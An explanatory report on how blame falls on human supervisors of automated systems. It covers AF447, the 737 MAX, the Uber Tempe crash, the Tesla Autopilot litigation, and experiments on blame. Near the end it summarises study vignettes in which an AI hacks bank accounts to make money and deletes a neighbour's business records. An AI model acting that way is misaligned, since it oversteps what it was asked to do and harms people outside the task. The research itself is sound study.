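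The pilots also had control in the ordinary sense. The plane's control surfaces followed their inputs throughout, and lowering the nose early enough would have saved it. But like the operators at Three Mile Island, they did not understand what was happening. Whether they should have understood is harder to say. A voice repeated "STALL" for 54 seconds, which seems like enough, but BEA argued that pilots will act on such a warning only if they have met stalls before and have some attention to spare. BEA does not apportion blame and left that question to the courts.

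### Seventeen years in the French courts

French judges disagreed about the case for years. Investigating judges dismissed the charges against Airbus and Air France on 29 August 2019, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). In May 2021, appeal judges overruled them and sent the companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. A criminal court acquitted both on 17 April 2023. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as reported in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges, but then appealed the acquittal.

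After a hearing that lasted from September to November 2025, the court of appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. Its own summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*, attributes four faults to Airbus:

- Airbus had not given pilots a general message explaining the source of the failure in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
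- It had left the loss of airspeed in the "major" category. A "hazardous" grade would have allowed the European regulator to order changes in procedures and training, and would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
- It had kept silent and delayed when it could have warned airlines about the icing of the probes.

The court found two faults at Air France:

- Its training was missing or unsuitable for what the crew faced.
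- It had made too little use of its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009, and so had not given pilots the information they needed.

The judges held that each fault had indirectly but certainly contributed to the situation that made the deaths possible. Airbus had argued that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident, which would have broken the chain of causation between the company and the deaths. The court rejected this argument entirely and said the evidence did not support it.

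The 2023 and 2026 judgments differ mainly on causation. Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether this crew would have acted differently with a clearer message or better training, which no one can now test. The pilots' failure to respond to nearly a minute of stall warnings is a reason to doubt that they would have. But they lacked the information and practice that the companies could have supplied, and BEA had identified most of the same deficiencies in 2012.

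It is also still disputed when recovery became impossible. The court cited experts who believed the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, when the plane was at about that height. The timing matters because the lack of a recovery procedure could have caused deaths only while the plane was still recoverable.

The conviction does not mean that the pilots flew well. The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). In its summary of the faults, it rejected the claim that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause, but the pilots may still have made serious ones. They died in the crash and were not on trial. French law also makes a company easier to convict than an individual when a fault causes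 a death only indirectly, because ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, while an individual must have committed a more serious fault.

Each company received a fine of €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. The convictions are not final until it rules. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's own position at the first trial. Air France said its criminal liability had already been ruled out twice.

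The French pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), it welcomed the ruling as recognition that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error. The union exists to defend pilots, but on this point it agrees with the investigators.

Four months later, in a similar case, a criminal court in Paris convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash in Mali of a plane chartered by Air Algérie, which killed 116 people. The court found that negligent crew training had certainly contributed to the crash, and the fine was again €225,000. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) quotes a representative of the victims' families who said that Swiftair had tried to shift the blame onto the pilots, the autopilot and the manufacturer.

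### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Air France 447 stopped and left the pilots to fly, whereas on the 737 MAX it counteracted the pilots' inputs. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a false high reading made it push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

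A faulty reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had relied on pilots to stop such a failure, assuming that they would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, correct it with the control column and trim switches, and cut off the electric trim motor if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move without warning, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once. A congressional committee later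 found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, and that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, apart from an entry in a list of abbreviations. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times without knowing what was pushing the nose down. After that crash, Boeing pointed airlines to an existing procedure for a runaway tail, and named MCAS to them several days later. The Ethiopian crew cut off the trim motor, as the procedure required, but then could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

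Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said crews had in some cases not completely followed the company's procedures. The next month Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said pilots trained in the United States would have coped. This view had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same plane, cut off the trim motor, and landed safely, but they had the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

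Official findings then moved much of the responsibility to Boeing. Indonesian investigators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They also faulted maintenance and the crew's handling of the flight. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS. Most of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Later that year Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight.

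Ethiopian investigators published a final report in December 2022 that concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that the software was a cause but objected that the investigators had said too little about how the crew managed the trim and the engines. The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. Prosecutors said in 2024 that the company had broken the 2021 agreement, a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed, and in November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the government's request, after a new settlement worth more than $1.1 billion. Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA over training, was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

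In both cases, prominent people blamed the crews early on, and investigators and courts later shifted much of the responsibility to the companies. This took about two years for Boeing, whereas Air France and Airbus were convicted only after seventeen. The second MAX crash probably explains much of the difference. It came less than five months after the first, with a different airline and crew, and showed that the fault would recur whoever was at the controls, much as Fritz Hager's experiments had shown for the Therac-25. The Air France investigators had only one crash to study, and they had no flight recorders for nearly two years.

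The pilots also had the advantage of detailed records and a public investigation, which few other people who supervise machines have. Once searchers found the Air France recorders, investigators could study 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit sound, and a public agency had the time and duty to work out why the crew acted as they did. Without those records, investigators would still have known or guessed that the probes iced over and that the pilots failed to recover, but they probably would not have learned that the stall warning stopped when the pilots pulled the nose up.

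## Drivers who supervise automated cars: Uber in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot

Detailed records also exist of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The car stored its sensor data and a camera filmed Vasquez, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline accurate to fractions of a second.

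### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 65 feet a second, when its radar first detected Herzberg. The system classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it usually treated Herzberg as standing still, or a moment later as travelling along the next lane with the traffic. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system tracked her for about four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

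In the table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are estimates from the car's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to go | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 375 ft | Had not detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | 350 ft | Detected a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 243 ft | Predicted a vehicle moving along the next lane | Looking down |
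| 2.6 | 165 ft | Changed to "bicycle", standing still | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 90 ft | Changed to "other", partly in the way; planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 75 ft | Judged a collision imminent; held back braking | Looking down |
| 1 | 60 ft | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | 12 ft | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 1 ft | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

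The car did not brake 1.2 seconds before impact because Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. It gave Vasquez no alert during that second. Uber had also capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the cap could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

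Nobody could have used an alert with 12 feet to go. Vasquez's responses that night suggest roughly how long a person needs. Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, she began to steer about one second after looking up and braked at about 1.7 seconds, after the car had hit Herzberg. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late. Stopping from that speed takes nearly 70 feet of full braking, so to stop in time she would have had to brake within about a tenth of a second. In discussing this case, Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* quotes Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. He calls it "a recipe for tragic loss events" to tell people that a car drives itself and also expect them to react instantly to some failures.

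But an operator watching the road would not have needed an alert. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a curve. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and Herzberg was entering the next lane under working street lights. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

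That estimate looks cautious. Stopping from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, so a driver 243 feet away could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds, or 170 feet, before braking and still stopped in time. The Tempe police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been looking at the road.

The least certain point is how well the driver could have seen Herzberg. On the car's video, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

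### What Uber had taken away

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found much the same when it drove a standard Volvo at a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so it could have solved the conflict earlier.

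Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behavior on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet for the notes, which allowed it to run more cars. The journalist Lauren Smiley interviewed Vasquez and many of her former colleagues for *Wired*, in an article reprinted in Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*. Two operators whom Uber had dismissed for taking photos with their phones told Smiley that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second person back in every car.

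A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, according to the NTSB, and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew that its operators sometimes stopped watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's videos. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

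### The evidence against Vasquez

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her personal phone was streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. She had been through at least three weeks of training, including practice with people crossing unexpectedly, and she knew that Uber banned phones.

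Her explanation changed over time. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity at that point. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show, on a phone on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at her work phone, near her right knee, to follow messages from colleagues. Several former employees told Smiley that operators working alone were supposed to read those messages only on breaks or when parked. No trial tested either side's version. If the lawyers were right, some of the blame shifts to the way Uber organised the job, but she still was not watching the road.

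### Why the Board put her inattention first

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her, as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

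The order follows from the finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults. Uber's practices made Vasquez more likely to stop watching the road, and made it less likely that anything would compensate if she did. But Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the death too. Her inattention comes first because it was closer to the crash and watching the road was her job, but it did not clearly make more difference than Uber's decisions.

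The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes it partly a predictable result of the job. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. Still, the NTSB's ranking of causes influenced how others described the case. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an NPR report carried by LAist, said the NTSB had found Vasquez's failure to be "the main cause", and gave Uber's part in a later paragraph.

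### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum that the daughter said was in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with her parents and son.

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they handed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

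Michael Piccarreta, an Arizona defence lawyer who reviewed the case for *Wired*, suggested that Uber avoided prosecution because it was one step removed from the crash and could say that it had put a human in the car precisely to prevent crashes. This is only one lawyer's opinion, but if he was right, Vasquez's presence helped to protect Uber, however poorly the company had equipped her for the job.

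Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she faced four to eight years in prison. Piccarreta said prosecutors would have to show that she had grossly departed from the care a reasonable person in her place would have taken. The prosecution treated her as a distracted driver, but her lawyers wanted the court to judge what was reasonable by comparing her with other operators of automated cars, for whom distraction is a known hazard. They also complained that the grand jury had heard that she was watching television, but nothing about Uber's decisions. A judge refused to convene a new grand jury.

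Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, so no jury decided the question. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that with only one person in the car, such a crash had been bound to happen eventually.

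Tempe is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island or Air France 447. Vasquez had working brakes, probably enough time, and no misleading instruments. The main limit on her control was the difficulty of paying attention on a route she had completed 73 times, in a car that had prompted her to take over once in 39 minutes. This difficulty explains a wandering mind better than it explains streaming a television show. Flavio Beltran, one of the operators dismissed over a photo, rejected the idea that her lapse was much like his.

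The case fits the concept better in how the consequences were divided. Vasquez deserved some of the blame but received all of the criminal punishment, even though Uber had removed the other safeguards. Porter and colleagues use her as their example of a liability sink, which fits the criminal case but not the compensation, which Uber paid. She also did not fully protect the technology's reputation, since Arizona suspended Uber's tests and the company stopped testing on public roads everywhere for nine months. But a month after Polk cleared Uber, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division.

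### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Vasquez was a trained employee in a test car, while the owner of a Tesla with Autopilot does similar work without the training or the pay. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, and the driver must keep watching and be ready to intervene. But Tesla said in a 2016 promotional video, quoted in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

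On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee testified that he felt Autopilot had "failed him", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had led him to believe the system would make up for a mistake like his. But McGee had also pressed the accelerator to go faster than the speed limit, which turned off the cruise control's braking, as the Expert Institute explains. Unlike Vasquez, he had disabled a safeguard himself, whether or not he realised it.

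On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the verdict suggests that jurors accepted two main criticisms of Autopilot's design: that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

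McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the victims. The jury could therefore assign him most of the responsibility and still make Tesla pay. According to the Marquette article, this is unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. If McGee had sued Tesla, the same 67% share of responsibility would have left him with nothing in most states, where people who are mainly at fault for their own injuries cannot collect. A supervising driver can therefore bear the whole cost of a crash even when a jury finds the manufacturer partly responsible.

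### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

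Tesla's position is that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. The fullest statement of the case for reversal that its supporters have filed is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business groups. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the product was made. The victims' lawyers said that the car should have had three features:

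- a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. Braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars stop unnecessarily and caused other collisions. The groups add that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers of the obvious danger of not looking at the road, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety features.

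The victims' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla put it on the roads before it was safe. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". This test helps his side because inattention was foreseeable by 2019. The NTSB had already found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. After that crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers of partly automated cars find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention.

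The claim that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash is strongest for the moments when McGee was already looking for his phone on the floor with his foot on the accelerator. It is weaker as a reply to the proposal to block Autopilot, because he might not have reached for the phone if the car had not been steering. People in ordinary cars reach for their phones too, so nobody can know whether he would have.

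The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla at all, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, which can be very badly even if it caused only a third of the harm.

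### Settlements and prosecutions

Few other juries have considered these questions. In 2023 a California state jury found for Tesla in a case about the death of Micah Lee, whose car had left a highway and hit a tree. Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has settled several cases before trial, including one in September 2026 that Carscoops reported in *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

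The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla avoided a jury trial by settling a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The terms are confidential, so the settlement doesn't show how a jury would have divided the blame between Tesla and the driver.

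Prosecutors have also charged drivers. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. The state charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. LAist describes the case as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car. The driver later pleaded no contest and, like Vasquez, received probation.

Data from the car is often needed to show whether such a driver could have prevented a crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That is strong evidence against the driver, but drivers who need such data for their defence may have trouble getting it. In the Benavides case,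 Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher then recovered it. Judge Bloom penalised the company in October 2025 for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek.

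## Whom people blame when a human and a machine fail together

In experiments, researchers can compare how people judge a human and a machine for the same mistake by describing one crash to many people and changing only who was driving. A real crash doesn't allow this comparison. Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating the people, machines and companies involved.

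### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave American participants stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver drove the car, while the monitor watched and had to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the monitor made a mistake, by swerving off a safe course. In others, both made mistakes when the main driver kept heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they were so similar.

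When only the monitor made a mistake, people blamed a human monitor (87) and a machine monitor (84) about equally. The results were different when both drivers had failed. These are the average ratings from a study of 786 people:

| Main driver | Monitor | Blame on main driver | Blame on monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
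| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The second row describes a car like a Tesla on Autopilot. People blamed its human monitor more than the machine, as Elish's idea predicts. But they blamed that human no more than one who had failed to correct another human. The difference was in the machine's rating, which fell by about 11 points when its monitor was a person. A second study, of 779 people, found the same effect. A machine that drove alone scored 76, the same as a human who drove alone, but only 60 if a human was supposed to be watching it. Some participants in that study rated the car and others rated its manufacturer, so the reduction in blame would help the company too.

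Awad and colleagues could not explain the discount. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not simply expecting less of the machine. The discount disappeared in a third study, of 973 people, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

### Why another experiment found the opposite

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reported two studies, with 198 and 317 people, and in both, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones overall. Each person read five or six stories about crashes, either all with human drivers or all with automated ones, and rated the driver. Some of the situations were simple and some were complex. The second study also included novel ones, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stopped vehicle. People were more forgiving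 of mistakes in harder situations.

The two papers share an author, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Franklin and colleagues put only one driver in each car, so participants had no negligent human to blame instead of the machine. Awad and colleagues found the discount only when a machine shared the driving with a human and both made a mistake. Franklin's drivers should therefore be compared with the lone drivers in Awad's second study, where human and machine scored the same. Even there the disagreement is small. Awad's story, in which a car fails to avoid a pedestrian, most resembles Franklin's simple situations, and the second Franklin study was inconclusive for those. Franklin and colleagues also accept that their differences may look small on a 100-point scale.

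There is still some evidence that people hold a machine driving alone to a stricter standard. Franklin's participants thought a mistake more likely when a machine was driving, so the stricter standard doesn't come from expecting machines to drive better. *Humans, machines, and double standards* (2023) also found that people generally judged human drivers' actions in crash dilemmas more permissible than those of autonomous cars. The paper suggests that this is because people can more easily imagine themselves in the human driver's position.

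Moral crumple zones require a human and a machine to fail together, so only the two-driver experiments are relevant to them. But Awad's stories didn't suggest that the human monitor was short of time or attention, so they don't show whether people blame someone less for having limited control.

### Drivers who could not take over in time

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and analysed the answers of 238. In each story, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been paying full attention. In the others the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choice (looking for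 a podcast or reading the news) or because their mind had wandered to dinner or a holiday.

Participants understood that distraction made a driver less aware of the road and less able to take over, yet they held the driver mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver, and about 65 points lower for the car. Participants' ratings of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how much responsibility they assigned, and blame did not shift toward the manufacturer when the driver was less able to prevent the crash.

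Participants blamed the driver who chose to read the news and the one who started daydreaming about equally, although with roughly 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. These judgments could be defended on the grounds that the drivers had made themselves unable to respond, but that applies less to the driver who started daydreaming. Many participants explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and knew that it needed supervision. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less.

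This is the best experimental evidence for Elish's claim, because people recognised that the driver had less control but blamed the driver no less. However, most participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and the researchers did not tell them how hard such cars are to supervise. A defence lawyer would explain that difficulty to a jury, and nobody knows how much it would change the jury's judgement.

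### AI agents and the people who give them goals

People sometimes blame the machine more than the nearest human. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

A follow-up with about 160 people varied how much the user had decided. When the user had ordered the hacking, blame on the user rose to 87 and blame on the AI fell to 47. When the AI had chosen the hacking itself, people again blamed it more, whether or not the user had set the goal of making money. When an AI instead ordered a human to hack the accounts, people still blamed the human more, 87 to 57. People mostly blamed whoever had chosen to do wrong, and if both had, they blamed the human more.

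This differs from the driving studies, probably because the drivers were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, whereas this user had only set a harmless goal. If the user had been required to approve each step, the results might have been closer to those of Beckers and colleagues, but Carro and Lagnado did not test this.

Blame on the user also depended on who else was in the story. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Ratings of the user fell significantly, while those of the AI barely changed. In a separate version, they described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and this change alone reduced blame on the user from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. An experiment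 that leaves out the developer may therefore exaggerate how much people blame the user.

### Who gets the AI's share of the fault

A jury cannot order an AI system to pay compensation, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on it. They recruited 199 American adults as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each then judged two of four cases:

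- A man made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to stage a false kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition fell ill after following a friend's fasting advice along with an AI diet plan.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records.

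The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that had developed the system and put it into service). Of the 190 who had passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI could not legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

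Three jurors who began with the same split in the manuscript case show how differently people did this:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the deployer. Juror B kept the three remaining parties in the same proportions, which slightly raised each one's share. Juror C moved fault away from the deployer, although the deployer had built the system.

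Whether Juror B shifted blame onto the victim and user depends on the standard. If the deployer should answer for everything its system does, B shifted blame, as did the jurors in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had blamed the AI. The extra fault went to the user alone in 31 of those 71 judgments, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If the fair result is to keep the old proportions, B shifted no blame, and the number of judgments that did falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

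The deployer usually took some of the AI's share of the blame, but seldom all of it. By the stricter standard, it took roughly all of that share, or more, in the remaining 26 of the 97 judgments. By the proportional standard, in nearly three quarters of the judgments it took at least about as much as its original share of the fault would imply. Nguyen and colleagues report how often blame moved to the victim or user, but not what fraction of the AI's share the deployer took on average.

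The results partly support Elish, since blame that people first put on a machine often ended up with its user. But the victim is not a moral crumple zone in her sense, and none of the users had the job of supervising the AI. Some users had also been careless, like the editor who uploaded the novel without asking. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some answers may have changed only because people reconsidered them.

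In their opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026), Killoran and Park warn that blaming the AI can shield the company behind it, but they think institutions can learn from such blame. For example, if people complain that they could not change a system's decision, the system's design may have taken too much control away from them. Killoran and Park offer this as a way to investigate failures and do not test whether the complaints are accurate.

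### How supervising humans judge themselves

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people accept more responsibility for a shared mistake when they work with an AI than when they work with a human colleague. In four experiments, participants read about a two-member team that approved bank loans. An investigation later found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the participant or, in some versions, on an employee in the story).

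| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | Employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 (601 people) | Employee's | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 56 | 45 |

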